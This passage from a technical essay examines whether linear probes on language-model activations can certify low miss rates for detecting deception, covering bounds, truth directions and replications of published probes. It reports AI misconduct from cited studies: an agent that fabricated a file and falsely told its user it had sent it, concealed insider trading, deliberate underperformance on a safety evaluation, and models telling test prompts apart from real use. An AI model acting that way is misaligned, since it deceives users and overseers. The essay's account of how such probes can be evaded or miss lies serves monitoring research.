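Lee and colleagues propose a definition that includes such a limit. It fixes a model, a location in the model, a distribution D over inputs and a feature. The specification of the feature has four parts: the set of values it can take, the function f that gives its value for each input, a loss that scores the readout's estimates, and a tolerance e, which is zero or more. The feature is linearly represented at that location over D if there are weights W and a constant b such that

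E[loss(W a(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ e,

where a(x) is the activation at that location and E is the average over inputs x drawn from D.

The definition then adds a separate condition for use. The model uses such a representation over D if a specified intervention, a rule that replaces each activation with an altered one, produces the corresponding counterfactual change in the model's output behaviour.

This definition needs no word pairs and applies at any layer. It covers ordinary probes, whose weights and threshold come from labelled examples. The location can combine several positions in the text, which suits deception because a deceptive answer may run over many words. Showing that no linear readout achieves an average loss of e or less would refute the claim for that model, location, feature and distribution.

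### Readability and use

To connect reading with steering outside the last layer, Lee and colleagues note that adding a multiple of v to an activation raises the score along v by a predictable amount. This is true of any vector, including one the model ignores, so it is not evidence that the model uses v.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found such readouts, which the model ignores. They gave Llama-2-7B the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century, each followed by "was born in 19", and fitted linear readouts of the birth year to activations from layer 8. To test whether the model used a readout's direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with the same component from another person's. If it did, its predicted decade should have moved towards the other person's.

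With an ordinary least-squares readout, the mean squared gap between the predicted decade and the other person's decade was 13.7, the same as without a swap. A second readout carried a penalty on large weights, and the researchers used the swap test itself to set the penalty's strength. This readout reduced the gap to 7.1. Accuracy on new data isn't a reliable way to detect an inert readout. In a toy transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the least-squares readout was about ten times as accurate on new data as the penalised one, but pushing activations along the least-squares direction barely affected the output.

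*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) helps to explain why a good readout can be a bad steering vector by pointing out that the two are different kinds of object. If one doubles the first entry of every activation, one must also double the steering vector's first entry to keep its effect the same, but halve the readout's first weight to keep its score the same. The failed swap therefore shows that the least-squares weights are a bad direction to push along, but the model may still use the birth year through another direction.

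A detector needs only readability, because its miss rate depends on the scores and not on what the model does with the information. Requiring a direction that the model also uses could make the detector worse. Emneby and colleagues also trained a direction purely to succeed at the swap, and it did best at that, with a gap of 6.4. But a readout along this direction had a squared error of 0.69, compared with 0.25 for the penalised readout, on a scale where always guessing the average year gives an error of 1.

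Whether the model uses the direction matters more when someone wants to apply the detector outside D. A readout may rely on something that merely accompanies deception in D, such as an instruction to lie. If the model deceives by means of the direction, the direction is more likely to be active in new cases of deception. The relevant experiment is to remove the vector. Making an honest model deceive by adding the vector shows that one route to deception exists. There is reason to doubt that other routes exist only if removing the vector prevents deception across many kinds of cases. Lee and colleagues leave the choice of intervention open. They set a tolerance for readability, but none for how often the output must change as predicted.

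A strong effect on behaviour also doesn't show that a vector represents the intended concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, compared steering vectors for 950 concepts in the small chat model Gemma-2-2B-IT with the directions that sparse autoencoders found for the same concepts. The steering vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the matching directions. This means that readability and use need separate evidence, though it doesn't prove that the vectors miss the concept, because autoencoder directions can themselves be unreliable.

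### What average error implies about misses

The simplest loss is the 0–1 loss, which counts 1 for each wrong classification and 0 for each correct one. Its average is the share of all outputs that the detector gets wrong. If p is the base rate of deception in D, this share is

p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

Both terms are at least zero, so if the total is at most e, then

miss rate ≤ e/p and false-alarm rate ≤ e/(1 − p).

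When deception is rare, the limit on false alarms is strict and the limit on misses is loose. For a base rate of one in a thousand, the two limits are:

| Average error e | Highest possible miss rate | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | about 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | about 0.01% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | about 0.001% |

When one output in a thousand is deceptive, a detector that never flags anything has an average error of 0.001, or 99.9% accuracy. With that tolerance, the claim that deception is linearly represented is true of every model at every layer, even a model with random weights. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires an accuracy of 99.999%. This requirement can't be relaxed without further assumptions, since all of a detector's errors may be misses.

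Researchers often fit readouts by minimising the squared error, (s(x) − f(x))². With the threshold at 1/2, a missed deceptive output has a true value of 1 and a score below 1/2, so its squared error is more than 1/4. Markov's inequality says that if a quantity is never negative and has an average of at most e, it can reach 1/4 in at most a share 4e of cases. Missed deceptive outputs therefore make up at most 4e of all outputs, and dividing by the base rate gives

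miss rate ≤ 4e/p.

If one output in 1,000 is deceptive (p = 0.001), guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires an average squared error of at most 0.0000025. A readout that always gives 0 has an error of 0.001. A readout that gives 0 for honest outputs and just under 1/2 for deceptive ones has almost three-quarters less error, but it still misses every deceptive output.

A lower threshold would catch all of these. By the same argument, for a threshold t between 0 and 1, the miss rate is at most e/(p(1 − t)²) and the false-alarm rate is at most e/((1 − p)t²). With p = 0.001 and e = 0.00001, lowering the threshold from 1/2 to 0.2 reduces the limit on misses from 4% to about 1.6% and raises the limit on false alarms from 0.004% to 0.025%. This change is worthwhile, but the limit on misses stays above e/p, which is 1% here, for any positive threshold.

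The birth-year experiment shows how demanding these figures are. On new data, the penalised readout of Emneby and colleagues had 28% of the squared error of a constant guess. A deception readout that did equally well at a base rate of one in a thousand would have a squared error of about 0.00028. The upper limit on its miss rate at a threshold of 1/2 would then be 112%, so it could still miss every deceptive case.

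### Separate tolerances for deceptive and honest outputs

The base rate causes trouble only because the definition averages over deceptive and honest outputs together. One can instead require a single readout to satisfy two limits:

E[loss | deceptive] ≤ e₁ and E[loss | honest] ≤ e₀.

With 0–1 loss, the miss rate is then at most e₁ and the false-alarm rate at most e₀, whatever the base rate. With squared error and a threshold of 1/2, the limits are 4e₁ and 4e₀. A detector that never flags anything has a 0–1 loss of 1 on deceptive outputs, so it doesn't satisfy the claim for any e₁ below 1. For squared error, both tolerances should be below 1/4, because a readout that always gives 1/2 has an error of 1/4 on both groups.

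The base rate now matters only for choosing e₀. Both limits have to hold for the same weights and constant, because separate readouts for the two groups would make the claim trivial again.

The repair works for deception as a whole but not for rare kinds of it. If one kind makes up a share q of deceptive outputs, the detector may miss up to e₁/q of that kind. With a tolerance e₁ of 1%, it may miss every case of a kind that makes up 1% of deceptive outputs.

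With 0–1 loss, the first limit is a limit on the miss rate. As with uniform error, the assumption then amounts to the guarantee, so the assumption needs support from data.

### When a perfect fit is no evidence

The definition requires only that suitable weights exist, and for a small collection of texts they nearly always do. A linear readout of d activation entries has d weights and a constant, or d + 1 adjustable numbers. Requiring a particular score on each of d + 1 texts gives d + 1 linear equations. If the activations are in general position, meaning that no flat surface of dimension d − 1 contains all of them, the equations have exactly one solution. A readout can then fit any labels perfectly, including labels assigned by coin toss.

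Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. There are 2^N ways to give N points one of two labels each. Cover's theorem, which *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates for boundaries through the origin, says how many of them a linear readout can reproduce. Counting the readout's constant as one more dimension, the number is

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

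where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points that a readout can reproduce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if the boundary between the labels can pass through the new point, since a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways is the count for the old points in one dimension fewer. Repeating this step gives the formula.

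In a plane, a readout can reproduce all 8 labellings of three points that don't lie on a line, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, it fails on the two labellings that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. At a width of 4,096, a readout can reproduce every labelling of 4,097 texts and half the labellings of 8,194. At 8,500 texts, the share is below one in 2,000.

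*Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that general position is a weak condition. If the activations lie in a smaller subspace, the count still applies with that subspace's dimension. A perfect fit to a few thousand labelled examples is therefore no evidence that a layer of this width represents deception. If D is the uniform distribution over such a set of examples, the definition holds with e = 0 for every feature. Separate tolerances don't prevent this, because both errors are zero.

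The birth-year readouts are an example of this problem in real activations. Emneby and colleagues fitted the least-squares readout to 80% of their 8,000 prompts, and its squared error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. Overfitting alone would produce almost exactly this gap. By the standard formula for normally distributed data, the error on new data is about 1/(1 − d/n)² times the training error, where d is the number of entries and n is the number of examples. With 4,096 entries and 6,400 examples, the factor is 7.7, which predicts an error of 0.39. The penalised readout's squared error was 0.27 on the training prompts and 0.28 on the rest.

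The statement therefore has to concern a distribution from which researchers can draw new cases. They can fix the readout first and then test it on new cases. The number of labellings it could have fitted then no longer matters, and they can use standard statistics to bound its average error from the test counts. Or they can restrict the readouts they consider, so that a good fit to the training data is itself evidence.

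### Limiting the size of the readout

A common restriction limits the length of the weight vector relative to the margin, which is the distance by which scores clear the threshold. With scores shifted so that the threshold is zero, deceptive outputs should score at least the required margin ρ and honest ones at most −ρ. Let r be the greatest length of any activation and Λ the greatest allowed length of the weight vector. An extra entry of 1 in each activation accounts for the readout's constant. The relative margin g = ρ/(rΛ) is the quantity that matters. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves g unchanged, because it multiplies both ρ and Λ by ten.

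Lecture notes from IISc, the Indian Institute of Science, give a bound for classifiers of this kind. It contains a term for how easily the allowed readouts can fit random labels, which notes from the University of Oxford limit to rΛ/√n for linear readouts. Together they imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ over n randomly drawn training examples, every allowed readout satisfies

error ≤ share of training examples that fall short of the margin + 2/(g√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

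The width of the layer doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose the relative margin is 0.1, all training examples clear it, and δ is 5%. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the error is 21%. With a million, it is 2.1%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 4.5 million. If one output in a thousand is deceptive in the distribution the examples come from, guaranteeing that at most 1% of deceptive outputs are missed requires a bound of 0.001%, which takes about 4.5 trillion examples.

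Treating deceptive outputs separately helps here too. The bound covers all allowed readouts at once, so it holds for a random sample of deceptive outputs alone, even if honest examples also influenced the choice of readout. A miss rate of 1% then takes about 4.5 million deceptive examples, still far more than anyone is likely to collect and label.

The bound correctly guarantees nothing about a readout that only memorises its labels. If n activations have equal length and are mutually perpendicular, a readout through the origin can fit any labels, but its relative margin is at most 1/√n. The middle term is then at least 2, so the bound allows an error of 100%.

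A relative margin of 0.1 may be optimistic. For a rough estimate, suppose that each activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular feature vectors of length 1 and that the deception score is exactly 1 or 0. The relative margin is then about 0.1 with 20 active features and about 0.045 with 100, so the same guarantee needs about five times as many examples with 100 features as with 20.

Better bounds reduce these numbers considerably. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) cites an earlier result that if every training example clears the margin, the error falls roughly in proportion to ln n/(g²n). If the unspecified constant were 1, about 120,000 examples would be enough for an error of 1% at a relative margin of 0.1. The paper's own bound is asymptotically tight, so further proofs of this type can improve little except the constant.

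The restriction also depends on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on the length of the weights is not invariant under a general change of coordinates. Stretching all activations along the deception direction can increase the relative margin, even though linear readouts can still reproduce exactly the same labellings. Anyone who states the hypothesis with a margin therefore has to fix the coordinates before looking at the training data. Testing one fixed readout on new cases avoids this issue and needs far fewer examples, because the bound no longer has to cover every readout the researchers might have chosen. Both methods still require correctly labelled examples drawn from D.

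## A claim about truth instead of deception

Labelling a simple factual statement as true or false is much easier than judging whether an output is deceptive. One can therefore assume that a linear readout recovers whether the model holds a statement to be true, instead of assuming that it recovers deception directly. The detector then compares the readout with the model's output.

"Holds true" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the readout. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. A lie is then an assertion that the model believes to be false. This excludes honest mistakes, and researchers can check a label by asking the same question again without the pressure.

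### Why readable ingredients don't make a readable lie

Suppose the model answers a yes-or-no question. Let h be 1 if the model holds that the answer is yes and 0 if it holds that the answer is no. Let a be 1 if it answers yes and 0 if it answers no.

| Holds yes (h) | Says yes (a) | Says the opposite of what it holds true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the exclusive-or of the other two, meaning that it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear readout of h and a has the form s(h, a) = w₁h + w₂a + b, so for any weights

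s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1).

If both lies scored above a threshold and both honest answers below it, the left side would be larger than the right side, which is impossible.

The same equation puts a lower bound on the uniform error. With an error of at most e, the two lies score at least 2 − 2e in total and the two honest answers at most 2e, so e must be at least 1/2. A readout that always gives 1/2 achieves this bound. A threshold can get three of the four rows right. For example, flagging every case where h + a is at least 1 catches both kinds of lie but also flags every honest yes.

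A model could therefore satisfy the representation hypothesis perfectly for both what it holds true and what it says, and still have no linear readout for lying. The proof doesn't rule out such a readout, because it only covers readouts that use h and a alone, and an activation has thousands of entries. A network's layers also perform non-linear steps, so the network may compute the exclusive-or itself and store it along a separate direction. Each model has to be tested for this.

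The Othello network that Lee and colleagues cite stores one feature of this kind linearly, but not a closely related one. The network learned to predict legal moves from records of games. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that linear probes for the colour of the piece on each square did poorly, while non-linear probes did well. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) took the same network and relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Black pieces are "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves, so colour is the exclusive-or of "mine" and whether the move is odd, up to a swap of labels.

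With these labels, linear probes reached 91–99.6% accuracy, depending on the layer, compared with 62–75% for the labels black, white and empty. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 90.8–99.5% for the relative labels. Even the probe with 75% accuracy probably recovered little information about colour. On average, about 46% of squares are empty over a full game of 60 moves, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of every piece would be right about 73% of the time.

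Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses the relative labels. They changed the state of a square by adding a probe's direction to the activations, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged.

Someone who tested this network only for colour would have rejected the linear representation hypothesis for it, but would have accepted the hypothesis if they had tested only for "mine". Colour is still recoverable in two steps, by reading "mine" and then checking whose turn it is. A lie detector can likewise read one feature and then check a second fact.

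### The miss rate of a two-step detector

A two-step detector reads what the model holds true and what it says, turns each reading into a yes or a no, and flags the output if they differ. In a lie, the true values differ. If both readings are right, the detector flags the lie. If both are wrong, they still differ, so it flags the lie again. It misses only when exactly one reading is wrong. Let e_h and e_a be the error rates of the truth reading and the assertion reading on deceptive cases. Then

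miss rate = e_h + e_a − 2 × (share of cases in which both are wrong) ≤ e_h + e_a.

If the truth reading is wrong on 5% of lies and the assertion reading on 1%, the detector misses at most 6% of lies. Likewise, the false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two error rates on honest answers. If both readouts have a uniform error below 1/2, the detector makes no mistakes on the covered cases. The hypothesis then needs only linear readouts, and the comparison is the only non-linear step.

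The assertion reading doesn't have to use activations, because a person or another model can usually tell what the model's answer asserts from its text. The representation hypothesis therefore only has to support the limit on e_h.

That limit has to hold on deceptive cases, which is the weak point of the approach. The approach is attractive mainly because researchers can train the truth readout on ordinary statements, without collecting any lies. But h and a are equal in honest answers, so a readout that recovers what the model says would look like a perfect truth readout. It would be wrong on every lie, and the detector would miss them all. A guarantee therefore needs the assumption that the truth readout stays accurate when the model says the opposite, and good results on honest answers don't support that assumption.

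Longer outputs make false alarms more common. If replies contain 20 factual claims each and the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest claims, it flags about 18% of entirely honest replies, assuming the errors are independent.

The bound also covers only deception by false assertion. A model can mislead with true statements, for instance by listing the nine tests a product passed and leaving out the one it failed. Even perfect readings give no warning in this case, because everything the model says agrees with what it holds true. They also give no warning when a model leaves out a fact the user needs. When a model claims not to know something, the claim is about its own knowledge, so reading the truth of a statement about the outside world doesn't settle whether the claim is a lie.

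If false assertions of the covered kind make up a share q of all deceptive outputs, the guarantee for deception as a whole is only

miss rate ≤ (1 − q) + q(e_h + e_a).

With q = 80% and a combined error of 6%, the limit is about 25%, and most of it comes from the cases left out. The detector would also flag a villain's lies in a requested story. These are false alarms, but the limit on false alarms given above doesn't include them.

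### Evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested the LLaMA-2 models on simple factual statements that the models very likely understood. The activations for true and false statements separated clearly, even though the models weren't asked to judge them. They also checked that the separation didn't just reflect how probable the text was. For negated statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", the largest model tended to assign lower probability to the true ones, with a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability.

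Earlier truth probes often failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark compared the direction separating true from false statements about cities with the direction separating true from false negations of those statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found that the two directions were opposite in early layers, perpendicular further on, and aligned in later layers.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures with two directions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximated each activation as

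activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here t_G is a general truth direction. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for statements that contain "not". Its coefficient, τp, gives the truth of the statement with the "not" removed. For example, "Bhopal is not in India" is false (τ = −1) and negated (p = −1), so τp = 1, which is the truth value of "Bhopal is in India". Multiplying values of 1 and −1 is the same as taking an exclusive-or, up to a swap of labels. The model therefore stores the truth of the whole sentence and the truth of the claim without "not" along different directions, although the two differ by an exclusive-or with negation.

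The formula also shows why training on affirmative statements alone fails. True and false affirmative statements (p = 1) differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe can learn that sum as its direction. True and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P were perpendicular and equally long, their sum and difference would also be perpendicular, and the probe's score would contain no information about whether a negated statement is true.

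Reading the truth of whole sentences also makes the comparison step unnecessary. If a model denies that a bridge is safe, we can treat its reply as the assertion "The bridge is not safe". The value of a is then always 1, and a lie is an asserted sentence that the model holds to be false. The network has already computed the exclusive-or by combining the safety of the bridge with the word "not".

Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier in this way on statements about six topics and their negations. It projects activations onto t_G and a negation direction, and fits a linear boundary between true and false in that plane. On topics left out of training, it was 93.9% accurate, about the same as ordinary logistic regression at 94.6%. To test it on lies, they gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 26 role-play scenarios, such as selling a house with termites, each with and without a reason to lie. The classifier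 was right on 93.8% of 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies. Logistic regression was right on 79%, so separating truth from negation seems to help.

This is encouraging for a readout trained on plain statements, but it sets only a weak limit on how many lies the readout could miss. An error rate of 6.2% over 104 replies is an average of about six and a half errors per training run. If all of these errors were missed lies, the miss rate would be 13%. The test also left out the other half of the 208 replies because they were ambiguous or fitted neither category. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few scenarios and that other kinds of statement may reveal further truth-related structure. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but not about other topics. A truth probe trained on too few topics could rely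 on such topic-specific clues.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why models might learn a truth direction in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of what came next. This makes a readable truth feature more plausible. But the training rewarded the toy model for judging whether the surrounding text was reliable, which doesn't guarantee an accurate readout when a model writes something false on purpose.

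### Lies about what the model knows

Al Zami and colleagues addressed denials of knowledge by adding the scores of two directions. In such a lie, the model knows the answer and says that it doesn't. If the model never falsely claims to know something, it lies only when both conditions hold, which is a simpler combination than an exclusive-or. A linear readout can detect this combination. Adding half of each value and subtracting 1/4 gives an error of exactly 1/4 in all four rows of the corresponding table.

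The persona direction comes from each model's answers to the same 30 questions in different roles. It is the average activation for 12 deceptive roles, such as "spin doctor" and "amnesiac witness", minus the average for 13 honest ones, such as "fact checker". The knowledge direction comes from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same scripted denials after both kinds. It is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds, which can't come from the wording of the replies because they are identical. Neither direction requires labeled examples of real lies.

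They tested the directions on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies produced by four open models. In its hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has been shown to know it. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Most honest replies say that the model knows the answer, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. A conventional supervised probe had an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

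To remove the clue in the wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." The persona direction had an AUROC of 0.721 on these replies, but 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. It had mostly responded to the words of a denial. The knowledge direction reached 0.793 (95% interval 0.728 to 0.852), and the supervised probe scored about the same, 0.779.

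An AUROC of 0.793 is far from a useful guarantee. At any threshold, the share of lies caught times the share of honest replies passed can't exceed the AUROC. So on these replies, the knowledge direction misses at least 20% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and no threshold brings both error rates below 11%.

Across the five Liars' Bench datasets for Llama, misses were much more common. Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset, using its own honest replies. The average miss rates were:

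| Detector | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 68% | 47% | 34% |
| Persona direction | 53% | 32% | 23% |
| Knowledge direction | 79% | 58% | 44% |
| Sum of both directions | 62% | 37% | 27% |

Adding the knowledge direction to the persona direction made detection worse at all three thresholds, although the sum did better on the identically worded denials. None of the six detectors in this comparison caught more than 47% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate on any of the four models.

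The knowledge direction also worked better on some models than others. On identically worded denials, it clearly beat random directions on Mistral (AUROC 0.840) and narrowly beat them on Qwen (0.602). It didn't beat them on Gemma, but that test had only 34 lies, which shared an opening sentence rather than the whole reply. Even the good results don't establish that the direction tracks what the model knows, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, and the direction might partly respond to the kind of question. Its training contrast also used questions that nobody can answer, while the honest denials in the benchmark concern questions that have answers the model doesn't know.

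## A trained deception probe and what its test results certify

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known deception probe, which several later papers use as their baseline. The probe learns, from true statements alone, to tell whether the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest.

### How the probe works

The probe reads the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model, after layer 22 of 80. Each training example pairs a simple fact with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. The researchers insert the fact as the model's reply instead of having the model write it, and they drop the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains that the activations then come from a point such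 as "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false. The remaining words are the same under both instructions, so the two versions differ only in the instruction.

A logistic regression, which fits a linear readout to yes-or-no labels, learns to predict the instruction from the activation at each token. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, used 306 pairs of the same kind of training data. At ten tokens per reply, that would give about 6,000 activations, fewer than the readout's 8,192 weights, so a perfect fit would mean little.

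The probe scores a response by scoring every token and taking the average. Because the readout is linear, this equals the score of the average activation, so the whole detector is still a single linear readout. But averaging can hide a short lie in a long response. If 20 tokens score 1 and the other 380 score 0, the response scores only 0.05.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of responses in ordinary chat unrelated to deception. They then tested it on role-played deception, on a simulated trader who conceals insider trading, and on a model that deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation, among other settings. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. They still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

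The design assumes that one linear readout at layer 22 of this model can separate the two instructions on plain facts and also pick out the model's own deceptive responses in settings absent from the training data. The readout must give those responses higher average scores than 99% of the model's ordinary responses.

Later replications suggest that the probe misses more deceptive responses than first reported. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses caught from at least 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't reveal such an error. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, rebuilt the probe and tested it on the role-playing set. Their version had an AUROC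 of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of deceptive responses, which they consider a match with the original.

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to ordinary chat. When Casademunt and colleagues trained such a probe on the smaller model Qwen3-VL-8B, it caught 90.1% of deceptive role-playing responses at the threshold set for 1% false alarms on chat, but its AUROC on the role-playing set was only 0.817. As noted for the knowledge direction, the share of deceptive responses caught times the share of honest responses passed can't exceed the AUROC, so the probe must have flagged at least 9% of the honest role-playing responses. A guarantee has to specify which honest outputs its false-alarm rate covers and which deceptive outputs its miss rate covers.

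### From test counts to a limit on misses

Suppose a fixed detector passes k of n deceptive test cases as honest. The observed miss rate is k/n, but the true rate may be higher, because the sample may have been lucky. Clopper and Pearson published the standard exact limit in 1934. The 95% upper limit is the largest miss rate m at which a result this good, k misses or fewer, still has a probability of at least 5%. It solves

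C(n, 0)(1 − m)ⁿ + C(n, 1)m(1 − m)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n, k)mᵏ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05.

If the detector misses nothing, only the first term remains, so (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Upper limit on the miss rate | Deceptive cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
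| One in a million | 3 million |

These limits are one-sided. Software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end after zero misses is about 3.7/n. In either case, the 95% describes the method. If the test were repeated many times, the upper limit would fall below the true miss rate at most 5% of the time.

Any misses increase the number of cases the test needs. If the detector misses 3 of 300 cases, the observed miss rate is 1%, but the upper limit is 2.6%. Getting the limit back down to 1% with three misses would take 773 cases. More testing also can't push the limit below the true miss rate for long. If the 2025 probe misses 1–5% of deceptive responses, a larger sample will only measure that rate more precisely.

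The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Casademunt and colleagues set their threshold using 1,000 ordinary responses, about ten of which score above it. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate on similar responses could be as high as about 1.7%.

These figures don't depend on the representation hypothesis or any other assumption about activations, but extending the result to cases outside the tested population would require the hypothesis.

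### When the cases are not independent or not from use

Test cases are often variations on a few scenarios. Cooney and colleagues built a test of about 5,000 responses, half of them lies, from 64 prompts that induce honesty and 64 that induce lying. If a detector caught all 2,500 or so lies, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.12% on its miss rate for new questions under the same 64 lying prompts. For new lying prompts, the researchers can count only one randomly chosen lie per prompt, so they have 64 independent cases and the limit rises to 4.6%. Even the 4.6% limit assumes that the 64 prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter.

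If the test cases don't come from actual use, the limit on the miss rate holds for the tested population but may not hold in actual use. Test settings can differ from use in ways that a model notices. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, and asked what job the person who wrote each prompt probably had. The model often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer, but rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

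Repairing the bound requires assuming what share of the deceptive cases in use the test represents. Any cases left out add their full share to the limit, as with deception by means other than false assertion, because the probe might miss all of them. If the test represents 90% of deceptive cases in use, a 1% limit on the miss rate becomes 10.9%.

### Why a high AUROC can hide many misses

The AUROC limits misses only weakly. At a threshold with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, a randomly drawn pair of one deceptive and one honest output has a chance of m × f that the detector passes the deceptive one and flags the honest one. The detector ranks every such pair the wrong way round. The chance of a wrong ranking is at most 1 − AUROC, so

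m ≤ (1 − AUROC)/f.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.99 therefore allows any miss rate up to 100%. An AUROC of 0.999, the best result of the 2025 probe, allows a miss rate of up to 10%. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% at this false-alarm rate, the AUROC would have to be at least 0.9999, and researchers would have to measure it precisely enough to confirm that.

A recent experiment with software agents shows how large the gap can be. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and put them under pressure, for instance with a notice from a superior or a corrupted file. One agent couldn't read a return label, so it wrote a text file under the original filename, emailed it and told the user it had sent the label. A language model judged each agent's report against the record of what the agent had observed and done.

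Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to detect reports that the record contradicts, which they call falsification. The falsification probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with such reports and 295 without. The last column below adds the Clopper–Pearson limit, treating the runs as independent.

| Neutral turns flagged | Deceptive runs caught | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
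| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 91% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 58% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 7.8% |

The probe missed more than four-fifths of the deceptive runs at the strictest setting, despite the high AUROC. At the loosest setting it missed none, but 37 cases are too few for a strong guarantee. The loosest setting may also flag many honest runs, because the false alarm rate in the table is per turn, while the catch rate is per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 5% per turn would flag 56% of honest runs of that length. The real share is probably lower, since false alarms are likely to cluster in certain runs.

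The experiment also probed a different model from the ones that deceived. The researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations. Their results therefore concern whether GLM represents a report as false. If Gemini were the monitored model, the hypothesis would have to be that Gemini represents its own deception, which this experiment doesn't test.

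### Better results on sabotage and hidden goals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, by their account the largest such collection. They avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false. In the training data, earlier parts of the transcript usually establish the truth, so the same label works for any competent model.

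The study tested four kinds of probe, each reading six layers. The simplest averages the outputs of six linear readouts, and the most complex is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. If only the complex probes had succeeded, the results would have supported a weaker hypothesis than the linear hypothesis. On most of the larger models, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, on which the linear probe scored 0.89 and the two most flexible probes scored 0.98.

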